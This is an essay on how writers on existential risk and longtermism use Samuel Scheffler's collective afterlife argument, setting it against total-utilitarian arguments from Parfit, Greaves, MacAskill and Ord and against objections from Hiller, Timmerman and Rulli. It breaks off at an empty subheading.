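# How existential-risk and longtermist writers use Samuel Scheffler's collective afterlife argument

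## Scheffler's argument and the total-utilitarian case for preventing extinction

In *The Afterlife*, the moral philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued that much of what people value in their own lives depends on their confidence that humanity will go on after they die. He calls humanity's continued life on Earth the collective afterlife. The phrase has no supernatural meaning, and Scheffler does not believe that anyone survives death.

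Scheffler's argument has drawn interest from people who write about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or otherwise permanently loses its long-term potential. Much of the philosophy on that subject starts from the idea that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Scheffler's argument does not depend on counting those lives, so some writers cite it as a further reason to prevent extinction. Others use it against longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, because it offers a way to care about the future without adding up the welfare of everyone who might live in it.

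### The asteroid and the infertile world

Scheffler gave *The Afterlife* as the Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in March 2012 and published it, with replies by other philosophers, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks each listener to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks most people would feel "profound dismay", even though they would not live to see it, and that many of their projects would come to seem less worth pursuing.

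Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example. A cure may be a long way off, so the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will ever find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would help patients only briefly, and most of its value lies in the people it would save over a long period. Scheffler accepts the obvious reply that people always give up on goals they know they cannot reach, but he is struck that everyone else's death would spoil the project for researchers when their own does not. They carry on cheerfully, knowing that they may well die before anyone finds a cure.

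The doomsday scenario is a flawed test because it kills the dead person's surviving family and friends suddenly and too early, which alone would horrify most people. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Everybody alive can live out a full life, and humanity ends as the last generation grows old. If people would still find this prospect appalling, fear for their loved ones cannot be the whole explanation. Scheffler grants that the scenario does not remove every other source of distress, because communities and traditions would still die out sooner than they otherwise would, and people attached to them would mourn that too. But for the people already alive, the infertile world differs from ordinary life only in that no new people are born. Everyone now living will also die before very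 long, and world leaders do not treat that as a crisis.

The horror might be selfish, since the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. Scheffler responds by adding robot carers to the story, and he finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. The horror might instead come from dashed expectations, in which case people who had always known they were the last generation would mind no more than we mind being mortal. Scheffler doubts this too, because he suspects such people would never have gained much confidence in their activities. He acknowledges that these are guesses about how people would react in situations nobody has faced.

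Scheffler draws what he calls the afterlife conjecture from the infertile world. It holds that people there would "lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", no longer see a reason for many of their usual pursuits, and lose their emotional investment in many of them. Scheffler stipulates that this is true and asks what follows. The conjecture is limited to "many" activities. In James's novel the apathy reaches even sex, food and music, which Scheffler finds suggestive, but his conjecture does not require it.

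Scheffler also allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would probably still matter a great deal, and might even matter more as a comfort, although friends usually draw on shared interests outside the friendship, and many of those interests would have lost their appeal. Putting a hotel on a square in Monopoly would be no less important than before, because it never mattered outside the game. It is less clear, he adds, whether people would still feel like playing, since part of the appeal of a game may be the rest it gives from things that really matter.

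The argument so far concerns what people would feel and believe. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, asks whether people need humanity to have a future or only need to believe that it has one. He concludes that Scheffler's answer is both. In another imaginary case, an all-powerful being offers people in a doomed world either a restored future for humanity or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Scheffler expects that hardly anyone would think the drug just as good. If so, people already take the value of their activities to depend on the future itself, though they might be mistaken. Scheffler thinks it implausible that they would be mistaken about cancer research, but he is less certain about purely intellectual work, such as a historian's study of Bulgarian military history. Anyone who wants to turn the conjecture into a reason to prevent extinction needs to show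 that the future itself matters, because if only belief mattered, falsely reassuring people would do as well as reducing the risk.

Scheffler also draws a bolder conclusion: in one respect, the survival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to people than their own survival. His reason is that people can lead full lives knowing that they will die, but could not if they knew that humanity would soon die out. Johnston objects in Boston Review that a condition of caring about things need not matter more than the things themselves, or else the Big Bang would matter most of all. Scheffler anticipates a version of this objection in the lectures. He compares humanity's future with a mineral whose absence from the diet might sap people's motivation, and replies that humanity's future, unlike the mineral, also matters to people in its own right. That is a fair reply to the charge that humanity's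 future is a mere background condition, but it does not show that this future matters more to people than their own survival. A case against extinction does not need that comparison, only the claim that the loss would be great.

### Four reasons to care about future generations

Scheffler ends the lectures by suggesting that people could tackle problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation because we depend on future generations, whereas philosophers usually stress how much future generations depend on us. *Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler 2018) develops this suggestion into four kinds of reason for wanting the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. He calls these reasons attachment-based because they come from what people already love and value. He contrasts them with reasons of beneficence, which come from a concern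 to promote the welfare of people, including those who do not yet exist. He allows beneficence a role, but thinks that some of our strongest reasons do not come from it.

Reasons of interest follow directly from the afterlife conjecture. If the value of a medical researcher's work depends on people who will carry it on and benefit from it, the researcher has an interest in such people existing. Scheffler resists the self-regarding reading that this suggests. Hilary Greaves, in her review *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, quotes his answer that future generations do not matter to us "solely because we have an interest in their survival"; we have the interest partly because they already matter.

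Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity that resembles love for a person. Someone who loves humanity will be distressed at the prospect of its destruction, as a parent is at a threat to a child. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain the idea by pointing to the sadness people would feel at humanity's end, beyond any regret about their own unfinished projects.

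Reasons of valuation concern the other things people treasure that would disappear if people did. Scheffler's examples, as Greaves reports them, include singing, dancing, jokes and family celebrations. Part of valuing such things is wanting them to last, so someone who cares about choral music has a reason to want there to be singers after today's singers have died.

Reasons of reciprocity are less familiar, because future people cannot change the past. Scheffler nevertheless sees dependence in both directions. Later generations need the present one to leave them a habitable planet, while people alive now need later generations to exist for much of their own work to have a point. Someone who responds to reciprocity in ordinary life should respond to it here too. These reasons are the hardest of the four to explain, and Meijers and Wolters find it "a bit elusive" how this sort of dependence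 produces a reason.

The four categories overlap. Greaves regards love of humanity as a special case of valuing something, and reciprocity as an addition to interest. Still, none of them requires an estimate of how many people will live in the future.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The utilitarian case does require an estimate. Its best-known statement is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

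His reason is the amount of time left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a day, five thousand years of history would take up less than half a second. If 1% of humanity survived a war, they might rebuild and live through the remaining time, but a war that killed everyone would rule that out.

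Total utilitarianism supplies the usual explanation of why this matters so much. It starts from an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others: an outcome is better the greater its total welfare. To this it adds that people ought to bring about the best outcome. A future person's happiness counts as much as a living person's, and every additional happy life improves the total. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion of them. The remaining 80 million look like a small addition until one counts everybody who might have descended from them. (The reasoning assumes that the survivors would recover. If they could not, the first war would already have cost nearly everything.)

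Non-utilitarians can also agree with Parfit's ranking. Parfit describes a second group, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world. They would regard extinction as extremely bad because the highest achievements are still to come, so their concern, like the utilitarians', is with losing what the future would have contained.

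### A billion expected lives

To quantify the utilitarian version, Greaves takes 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) as a fairly conservative estimate of the expected number of future people. An expected number is an average over possible futures, weighted by probability, so a small chance of a very large population can dominate the result. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the example of a 1% chance that a trillion people will live in each century for a hundred million years. That is 10¹² people in each of 10⁶ centuries, and 1% of the product is 10¹⁶. Even a 50% chance that there will be no future people at all would only halve such an estimate.

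Now suppose that some new technology raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 percentage points, or one in ten million. The expected loss is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹,

a billion lives. Greaves treats this as roughly equivalent, in welfare terms, to an event that wipes out 10% of the population over the next century. A cut of 0.00001% in the well-being of all future people would be about as bad. So a risk far too small for anyone to notice in daily life ranks with one of the worst disasters in history.

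The equivalence depends on two large assumptions: that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a life cut short, and that future lives are good on the whole. The expected loss is also proportional to the population estimate. In the smallest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for a million years at ten billion lives a century, which gives 10¹⁴ future people. The same one-in-ten-million rise in risk then means an expected loss of ten million lives, which is a hundred times fewer but still a great many for so small a change.

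Figures like these lead many people to longtermism, but longtermism does not require total utilitarianism. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding thesis, strong longtermism, which says that what matters most about our present choices is how they affect the far future. They use a total-utilitarian axiology as a working assumption, then argue that their conclusion still holds under several changes to it.

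### Starting from attachments or from outcomes

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference if humanity goes extinct seems to be that nobody survives them. The infertile world isolates this feature. A total utilitarian and Scheffler would both call that world a catastrophe, but for different reasons. For the utilitarian, the main loss is the welfare of the people who never live. That loss would be twice as great if twice as many people would have lived equally good lives, and no smaller if the last generation did not mind. Scheffler begins with the last generation's projects and affections, and what these give its members reason to want. His premises do not depend on how many people never live.

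Scheffler notices the contrast in his first lecture. The asteroid would end all love, joy and creativity, but also all torture, oppression and pain. Someone who judged the event purely by its consequences would have to calculate which side weighed more, and he thinks few people would respond to the news that way. He takes this as a sign that people care about more than bringing about the best consequences, and later uses this idea to argue against the search for a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes with different numbers of people. The evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. People may skip the calculation because they assume they know the answer. He mentions this possibility in a footnote and finds it implausible, but does not argue against it.

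The two cases also differ in whom they apply to. If the utilitarian is right about which outcomes are better, extinction is bad whatever anyone cares about, so a misanthrope has as much reason to prevent it as anyone else. Scheffler speaks for himself and for "any other people who share" his attitudes. A person with no love of humanity, and no projects or traditions that reach beyond their own death, would have little or no attachment-based reason to mind extinction.

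## Scheffler cited as an additional reason to prevent extinction

Most people have attachments that reach beyond their own death, which makes Scheffler's argument attractive to writers on existential risk. Some want a reason to prevent extinction in addition to the welfare of future people. Others want to motivate people who agree that the future matters but do little about it. The argument could also serve as a fallback, since there may still be strong reasons to prevent extinction even if total utilitarianism is false and the happy lives that extinction would prevent count for little. Success at one of these purposes doesn't guarantee success at another, because the argument could move people to act without giving them good reasons to.

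### Ord's five foundations

The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruism (EA) movement, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that reducing existential risk is the great challenge of our time. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The EA Forum's reference entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists the five "moral foundations" Ord gives for his view: the present, the future, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance.

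The foundation in the present is that a catastrophe could kill everyone alive and cause terrible suffering. Even someone who thinks that future people do not matter morally has reason to prevent that. The foundation in the future is Parfit's argument about everything that extinction would rule out. For the past, Ord draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Each generation adds to a stock of art, science and wealth that it did not create alone, so a generation that allowed extinction would fail in its duty to every earlier generation.

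The appeal to civilizational virtues treats humanity as something like a person, who can be prudent or reckless. Ord thinks neglecting existential risk shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". The argument from cosmic significance is that humans may be the only rational beings in the universe, in which case nobody else could replace what extinction would destroy.

Ord does not think people need to be longtermists to accept his conclusion. The EA Forum's *The Precipice* quotes him as saying that "there is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects". If the whole one-in-six risk were a risk of everybody dying at once, the expected death toll among the eight billion people alive today would be about 1.3 billion. The real figure is lower because some existential catastrophes would leave survivors and many people now alive will die of something else first.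 But even a tenth of 1.3 billion would justify a great deal of effort, without counting anyone not yet born.

None of these five arguments is Scheffler's, although two are similar. Ord's argument from the past resembles Scheffler's reasons of valuation, since both support preserving what people have inherited. But Ord describes a duty to the dead, which people could have even if they cared nothing for their inheritance, whereas Scheffler's reasons apply only to people who do care.

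The argument from the present is closer to Scheffler's in one way, because he also begins with people who are already alive. However, Ord's version depends on their deaths and suffering, so it gives much less reason to prevent the infertile world, where nobody dies early. Scheffler's conjecture would fill that gap, because it identifies a loss to the living other than death. It would make little practical difference to Ord's priorities, since the dangers he ranks highest, unaligned artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics, would probably kill enormous numbers of people. But if the value of those people's work depends on humanity having a future, a catastrophe would take away part of the point of what they had already done, as well as the years they had left.

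Jim Holt, reviewing Ord's book in The New York Review of Books, complains that Ord never fully explains why humanity's disappearance should matter to the living. According to the blog post *Obligations to Future Generations* (2022), Holt offers Scheffler's argument as a "nonmoralizing" corrective: people have a stake in humanity's future because many of their own projects depend on it. This is the motivational use. The blogger likes the idea but thinks Holt still moralises by telling people what they should want out of self-interest. The blogger recommends giving people Ord's facts and relying on the values they already hold. That might well work on readers who already care about the far future, but readers who don't are the ones who most need persuading.

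### Debts to the past

MacAskill also suggests, in the online end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism, that something like reciprocity might support concern for future people. Perhaps, he says, we should "pay it forward" because we have benefited from what earlier generations did. We eat fruit from plants that our ancestors bred over thousands of years, use medical knowledge that took centuries to develop, and live under laws that many reformers fought for.

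MacAskill does not mention Scheffler in this note, and his version of reciprocity differs from Scheffler's. In MacAskill's version, we benefit from what past people did and repay those benefits by helping future people. He grants that we may gain nothing from what future people do. Scheffler's version depends on rejecting a very similar claim, because he thinks we need future people.

MacAskill's version is easier to understand, since nobody doubts that people benefit from the work of the dead. It also applies to misanthropes, who have benefited from vaccines like everyone else. But it is not obvious that an unrequested benefit creates an obligation, or that ensuring more people are born is the right way to meet an obligation to a dead plant breeder. Scheffler's argument avoids both questions but relies on a less familiar kind of dependence. The two arguments rely on different facts, so someone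 could accept both, and doubting one would not necessarily mean doubting the other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog post *Burkean Longtermism* develops the appeal to inheritance more fully. He wrote it without knowing of the Oxford lectures in which Scheffler had presented his reasons for caring about future generations. Like Scheffler, he wants a deep concern for the distant future that does not come from valuing everyone equally regardless of when they live. His example is his great-grandmother, who was born in Germany in 1934, saw the firebombing of Dresden, and might live to meet a great-great-grandchild. He thinks people who have heard such stories will naturally ask what they are passing on to their own descendants.

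Aschenbrenner's view closely resembles Scheffler's, but he adds much that Scheffler's argument does not require. He trusts inherited institutions more than abstract reasoning and distrusts ambitious plans to steer the long-run future, pointing out that a medieval longtermist might have decided to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He favours economic growth and protection against old dangers such as war, plague and tyranny. Pandemics and weapons of mass destruction remain priorities, though he suggests they might be "less totalizing" than they are for other longtermists.

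Aschenbrenner worries about falling birth rates because a society with few children might lose interest in the long-run future. This worry contrasts with Scheffler's afterlife conjecture. If both are right, demographic change could weaken the attachments that give people a reason to protect the future. An argument from the welfare of future people doesn't have that weakness, at least as a justification.

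Aschenbrenner reached a similar position independently, which is some evidence for the motivational use. At least one person already involved with longtermists found inheritance more compelling than very large numbers. But he says he also has strong sympathies with the usual view, so his post does not show that such an argument would win over people with no sympathy for that view.

### What the surveys leave out

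Academic writers on extinction tend to mention Scheffler's view only briefly, as one of several. Mogensen begins his 2023 survey with the view that extinction matters because it would prevent flourishing lives, then turns to the view that humanity is worth conserving as an existing thing of value. He then says that many other views are possible and refers readers especially to Scheffler's two books.

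A few pages later Mogensen limits his subject to agent-neutral goods, whose value does not depend on any particular person's point of view. He does not claim that only these goods bear on what people ought to do. But the limit excludes much of what is distinctive in Scheffler, because the reasons Scheffler gives depend on what particular people love and are engaged in. Mogensen therefore acknowledges a possible further justification without testing it.

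Mogensen raises a preliminary question that matters for this use of Scheffler, which is what has to survive for humanity to count as having survived. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of computer-run minds derived from human brains. He expects that people who want to conserve existing things of value will care how closely these successors resemble us, and may not count radically alien descendants at all. Scheffler's reasons should also depend on this resemblance, because they come from a wish to sustain what people already value. A choral singer, for example, has little reason to be consoled by successors who have no use for music, however happy they are. Attachment-based reasons may therefore count against some futures that a total utilitarian would welcome.

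In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Michal Masny sorts the reasons to prevent extinction by whether they concern the last generation, the past or the future. Masny cites Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* under the last generation, whose members might suffer, die early or despair at knowing that everything ends with them. He cites Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* under the past, for the value of preserving what humanity has made. Parfit, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill are cited under the future.

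This convenient arrangement of the literature makes Scheffler's argument look weaker than it is. A sudden extinction that nobody foresaw would spare the last generation its despair, but it would still prevent the work of Scheffler's cancer researcher from saving the people it was meant to save, even if the researcher never found out. Love of humanity also doesn't fit neatly under the heading of the past, since someone who loves a person wants more than to preserve what that person has already done.

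Masny mainly discusses a proposal by Jonathan Knutzen, who offers another reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on welfare. Knutzen thinks humanity has unfinished business, above all in science, and that completing it would make human history more "collectively meaningful". On his account, this reason would no longer apply if science were ever finished, and would never have applied to a species that had started no such projects.

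Masny replies by comparing humanity with an individual. According to the philosopher Susan Wolf, a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects, and a person who has none has reason to find some. Likewise, a humanity that had drifted along passively would have reason to continue so that it could begin something worthwhile. Some worthwhile projects, such as art, also have no end, unlike building a cathedral. Masny concludes that these reasons work much like welfare-based ones, because both concern opportunities that extinction would close off.

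Scheffler's reasons differ in that they depend on existing attachments, so a humanity that had never cared about anything would not have them. This limits their scope, but it also means they do more than add another item to the list of goods the future might contain.

Masny remarks that none of the usual reasons to prevent extinction appeals to everyone, so an additional reason is useful as insurance. Some people accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have no moral reason to create happy people but do have reason not to create miserable ones. For them, the enormous number of happy future lives gives no reason to prevent extinction. Their love of humanity could still give them one, because it doesn't depend on those lives adding value. But they would have to weigh it against the miserable lives that a long future would also contain, and Scheffler's argument does not establish which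 consideration is stronger.

Scheffler's argument may also be less useful than people hope as a backup to total utilitarianism. A moral view can favour reducing existential risk without making it a priority, a distinction drawn on the EA Forum. Progress on existential risk may be harder than progress on, say, the welfare of farmed animals, and longtermists accept that difficulty because they think much more is at stake. Someone who gave up total utilitarianism and relied on Scheffler could agree that extinction would be terrible and still decide to work on something else.

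### Hiller's apples and oranges

Avram Hiller is the most explicit about motivation. In *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023), he says Scheffler's books can be seen as supporting longtermism "in a motivational sense". Greenhouse gas emissions suggest that people do not care much about future generations. But if Scheffler is right, people care far more than they realise, and should put much more energy into helping those generations. Hiller thinks this would support at least a limited form of longtermism, but he argues that Scheffler's reasoning is fallacious.

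Hiller disputes Scheffler's claim that future people matter more to us than our own survival, which relies on our being calm about mortality but horrified by the infertile world. He replies that people in the infertile world will die after an ordinary lifespan and will also have nobody to come after them, so their horror at the combination does not show which of the two matters more.

Hiller uses invented numbers to explain the mistake. They represent how much people value each situation.

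| | Humanity continues | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive go on living indefinitely | 11,000 | no value given |
| People now alive live for about 80 years | 10,000 | 100 |

Going from an indefinitely long life to an ordinary one lowers the value by 1,000 if humanity continues. Going from there to the infertile world lowers it by another 9,900. The conclusion that future generations matter almost ten times as much as our own continued life follows only if the values of the two things simply add up. In that case, the empty cell, where people live indefinitely but humanity has no future, would have to be 1,100. Suppose that people would in fact value that situation at 10,000. Then losing their indefinitely long lives would also lower the value by 9,900 if humanity had no future, and neither loss would be worse than the other.

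Hiller compares this with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is a nuisance, but the traveller will die if the oranges are lost too. It would be silly to conclude that oranges are more valuable, because the traveller could just as easily have lost them first. Hiller also suspects, while acknowledging that this is another guess, that many people, if forced to choose, would prefer an indefinitely long life for the present generation to an ordinary life followed by future generations.

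The objection succeeds against the comparison, but the bottom row of the table is enough for a case against extinction, because the end of humanity is an immense loss to people who live for about 80 years. Hiller considers a similar reply on Scheffler's behalf, which is that we are going to die, so what matters is how much we value future generations given that fact.

Hiller rejects this answer because people might care much less about future generations "at an even deeper level", and would then have little reason to act for their sake. This objection is unconvincing because a traveller who has already lost the apples should take great care of the oranges, even though the oranges would have mattered less if the apples had survived. People deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction are in the same position, because they are mortal.

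Hiller also considers a second reply, that Scheffler only wants to show that people are not egoists. He answers with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and explained that he would otherwise have been bothered all day. The usual response is that leaving the pigs could not have bothered Lincoln unless he cared about them. Hiller asks whether Lincoln would have taken a pill to stop caring. If so, perhaps he did not really value the pigs, and perhaps people who distract themselves from the future with their phones and jobs do not really value it either.

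Scheffler's case of the drug that produces a false belief in humanity's future does not settle the matter, because someone could refuse to be deceived about the future and still be glad to stop worrying about it. Hiller's suspicion is a problem mainly for using the argument to motivate people. People can have a good reason to act and wish they didn't, as with debts, but a concern they would rather not have is unlikely to move them to make sacrifices.

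The evidence about what people care about is mixed. Hiller reports that economists and psychologists broadly agree that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, but he allows that choices in shops may not reveal the deeper values Scheffler is trying to bring out. Psychologists have found some support for generativity, Erik Erikson's 1950 term for a concern for later generations that develops particularly in older people. Fiction is less helpful. Hiller points out that society in James's novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods for an old age in which nobody will look after them, and that in the film version the fighting continues even after a child is born.

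### How people ought to react

Even if Scheffler is right that people in the infertile world would despair, their despair might not be justified. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman accepts that people might react as Scheffler expects, and asks whether they should. Timmerman considers only how well those people's own lives would go, and assumes that society remains orderly.

Timmerman agrees with Scheffler about cancer research but is more doubtful of his view about work for people who are already alive. Suppose Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-evening exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and no one will photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that everyone has become infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to find the work less worthwhile. Scheffler could reply that she is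 also taking part in a tradition, which will now die out. Timmerman finds this unpersuasive but admits that reasonable people disagree.

Timmerman also thinks that people could make up for what they lost. Most jobs mainly benefit people already alive. There would be new work for therapists and career advisers, and no reason to save natural resources for later generations. Above all, by his figures, over a billion people live in extreme poverty, and a former cancer researcher could do a great deal of good by helping them. The researcher's life might then turn out at least as well as they had expected before the news, which is what Timmerman means by compensation.

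That is a low standard for deciding whether the future matters to people. If humanity continued, the researcher could still have switched to poverty relief, and might have had an even better life. Timmerman also acknowledges that there would be fewer worthwhile projects as the population shrank, which would be bad for the youngest members of the last generation. His argument still weakens Scheffler's reasons of interest, since people whose projects are easy to replace have less of a personal stake in humanity's survival. It does not directly affect reasons of love or valuation, which don't depend on how well one's own life goes.

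Timmerman doesn't think people should be cheerful about the end of humanity either. Someone who had planned their whole life around having children could reasonably grieve, even if they later found other things that were just as good. He also gives an impartial reason for regret. In his example, astronomers have overwhelming evidence that intelligent life is about to appear on a distant planet and flourish for hundreds of millions of years, but then discover that a black hole will destroy the planet first. Timmerman thinks we should be sorry, although nobody alive is any worse off and the planet's inhabitants would have shared none of our history or way of life. He argues that we should be sorry about human extinction for the same reason, which is that the world would contain much less good than we had expected. This reason is closer to Parfit's argument than to Scheffler's.

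## Whether Scheffler offers a rival to the utilitarian account

Timmerman concludes that there is an impartial reason to regret extinction, and Hilary Greaves suspects that Scheffler's reasons are much the same. If she is right, Scheffler's argument gives people more motivation to protect the future, but no separate explanation of why they should. Scheffler thinks that he is offering an alternative to the utilitarian account, and that philosophers who start from beneficence are wrong to do so.

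### Why Scheffler doesn't start from beneficence

In *Attachment and Axiology*, a chapter of his 2018 book, Scheffler describes the approach he opposes, which is to look for a satisfactory population axiology and then use it to work out how far people must promote the best population outcomes. But every axiology so far has consequences that many philosophers find hard to accept. Total utilitarianism, for example, implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

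Scheffler doesn't think agreement on an axiology would help much. In his 2015 lectures at Oxford, he asked what claim the winning axiology would have "on our motives", and why we should suppose that people do care, or should care, which outcome it ranks higher. A utilitarian can answer that people should care because the fact that one outcome is better than another is a reason to prefer it, whether or not anyone feels moved. The lack of agreement also matters less for extinction than for finer comparisons. Someone who cannot decide between ten billion very happy people and twenty billion moderately happy ones may still be sure that either is better than nobody, though some axiologies deny even that.

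Scheffler's main objection in the lectures is that the usual rationale for population axiology "underestimates and misrepresents our concern" for future generations. It underestimates the concern by leaving out reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. It misrepresents the concern as only a general wish for future welfare, when people also want the chain of generations to continue indefinitely and their successors to flourish. This is partly a claim about psychology, so it depends on evidence about what people care about, which is mixed.

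### The conservative disposition

Scheffler traces all four kinds of reason to what he calls a conservative disposition, a tendency to preserve the things we already value. He doesn't mean political conservatism. The idea comes from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended "a bias in favor of existing value". Cohen thought we should regret the destruction of a valuable thing even when something more valuable takes its place.

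Cohen compares two ways of adding value to the world. One adds something worth 5 units without any loss, while the other adds something worth 10 units but destroys something worth 5. Both leave the world 5 units better off, so a utilitarian has no preference between them. Cohen prefers the first because it doesn't destroy anything.

Scheffler focuses on what valuing something involves, rather than on the valuable things themselves. Anyone can recognise that an antique rug is valuable without being attached to it. Someone whose family has owned the rug for generations will be upset if it is damaged, and will see reasons to look after it that they don't have for other rugs of the same quality. Scheffler thinks these reasons are real, although others may outweigh them. He also thinks that attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can value the friends they have yet to make, or the children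 they have yet to conceive, in the way they value the ones they already have.

Scheffler bases our reasons to care about future generations, who do not exist yet, on our attachment to humanity and to activities such as music and science. These exist now, but they will last only if new people keep being born. On this part of his account, future people matter largely because they will continue something we already care about. A utilitarian's concern for them is more direct. If a person born in 2300 is in pain, that matters for that person's own sake, and it is hard to explain why without something like beneficence.

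Scheffler considers the objection that favouring what already exists is an irrational bias towards the status quo. He replies that he can't see what the alternative would be, since we couldn't be as attached to novels nobody has written as to those we have read. His reply is convincing about attachment, but utilitarians needn't ask anyone to love unwritten novels, only to give some weight to the people who would enjoy them.

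Scheffler allows a role for beneficence, "properly understood". In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) worries that a sense of moral obligation may be too weak to make enough people deal with the threats to future generations. He suggests that our other reasons for caring about our successors "may complement and cooperate with" moral motives. So he can disagree with utilitarians about which reasons are strongest and still be their ally in preventing extinction.

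### Greaves's reply

Greaves thinks Scheffler exaggerates even the disagreement about reasons. She calls the broadly utilitarian view the standard account, and takes him to object mainly that it makes concern for the future entirely a matter of moral duty and that it relies on sympathy to motivate people.

She answers both objections. The standard account is fundamentally about which outcomes are better. Most people agree that we have some moral reason to promote better outcomes, but whether we are obliged to is a further question. Scalar utilitarians do without duty altogether and only rank actions as better or worse. On sympathy, she replies that most utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have had a richer view of what moves people. These are good replies, but they leave open whether attachments provide reasons of their own.

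To settle whether Scheffler offers a rival to the utilitarian account, Greaves asks what kind of reasons he could be giving. They might be prudential, meaning based on self-interest. They might only describe what people already care about, and so not be reasons at all. Or they might be moral reasons, in which case she thinks they fit the standard account. She concludes that Scheffler has "oversold" the distance between his view and the utilitarian one.

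#### If the reasons are prudential

The prudential reading fits reasons of interest best, since people have a selfish reason to want their own work to be worth more. Greaves agrees that such a reason would be independent of the utilitarian case, but thinks giving it much weight would be "somewhat grotesque" when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. The selfish reason concerns only how much better someone feels about their own life as they cycle to work or hang out the laundry.

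A September 2021 post on the EA Forum, which summarises Scheffler's Oxford lectures, defends the prudential reading. It points out that Parfit spent a lot of time and money on photography, and that the utilitarian Peter Singer paid for private nursing for his mother, although both could have done more good by spending the money on malaria nets. If putting our own concerns first is grotesque, it is at least a familiar human failing that we should hesitate to condemn. The examples show that people may keep some time and money for themselves, but not that self-interest is a good reason to care whether humanity survives. Still, a self-interested reason can accompany better ones, and there is nothing grotesque about helping to put out a neighbour's fire partly because your own house is next door.

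Scheffler doesn't want this defence. He thinks we have an interest in future people's survival "in part because they matter to us". Greaves finds this reply obscure and argues that it makes reasons of interest redundant. If the basic fact is that future people matter *to us*, the reply relies on reasons of love and valuation again, and if it is simply that they matter, the reply relies on the standard account.

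Greaves is right that an interest that comes from caring about future people can't be the original reason for caring about them, but it can be a further reason. A parent wants a sick child to recover for the child's sake, and also has a great deal to lose if the child dies. That stake depends on the parent's love but is distinct from it. Scheffler's "in part" also allows for interests with other sources. A historian may want there to be later historians who will read and correct her work, and this is not mainly a concern for their welfare. Greaves could reply that the historian values history, so this is a reason of valuation. Scheffler would then have fewer kinds of reason, but this would not make the historian a utilitarian.

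Tina Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, raises a more damaging problem for reasons of interest. Meliorative projects, such as finding a cure for cancer, make things better for people. They are valuable only if there will be people to benefit, but Rulli argues that this doesn't count in favour of those people existing. It would be strange to want more patients just so that there is someone to treat. This undermines Scheffler's clearest example, the cancer researcher. The research loses its point if humanity ends, but the researcher needs some other reason to want humanity to continue.

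Rulli also asks why a doomed humanity should be worse off than a dying individual, who can often find much value in the time left. But she agrees with Scheffler that many of our activities presuppose humanity's survival, and that we are already committed to it.

#### If they only describe what people care about

Greaves thinks reasons of love and valuation may not be reasons at all. The standard account starts from the claim that future generations matter and concludes that they should matter to us. Scheffler, as she reads him, points out that they already matter to us. She sees a practical advantage in this, since people who learn that they care about the future may start to act accordingly. But if someone asks why they should worry about future generations, and we answer that they love humanity, they can then ask why they should love humanity.

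The Forum post's author replies that Scheffler clearly means to give reasons. The author suspects that Scheffler and Greaves want different things from a theory of value, with Greaves looking for universal truths and Scheffler starting from the attachments people happen to have. The author links this difference to the old puzzle of whether we value things because they are good or they are good because we value them, and admits having no settled view.

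Scheffler's case doesn't require the claim that things are good because we value them. In the Oxford lectures he says that valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and that belief could be mistaken. He also claims that when we value something valuable, we have reasons to protect it that other people don't have. For example, I ought to visit a friend in hospital, and that isn't just a fact about my psychology, even though my attachment to her is.

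So Greaves's charge of mere description fails unless she also denies that friendships give people special reasons, and few people would accept that denial. Her objection that Scheffler hasn't explained why anyone should love humanity is stronger, but utilitarians also have to stop explaining somewhere, since someone can always ask why welfare matters.

#### If they are moral reasons

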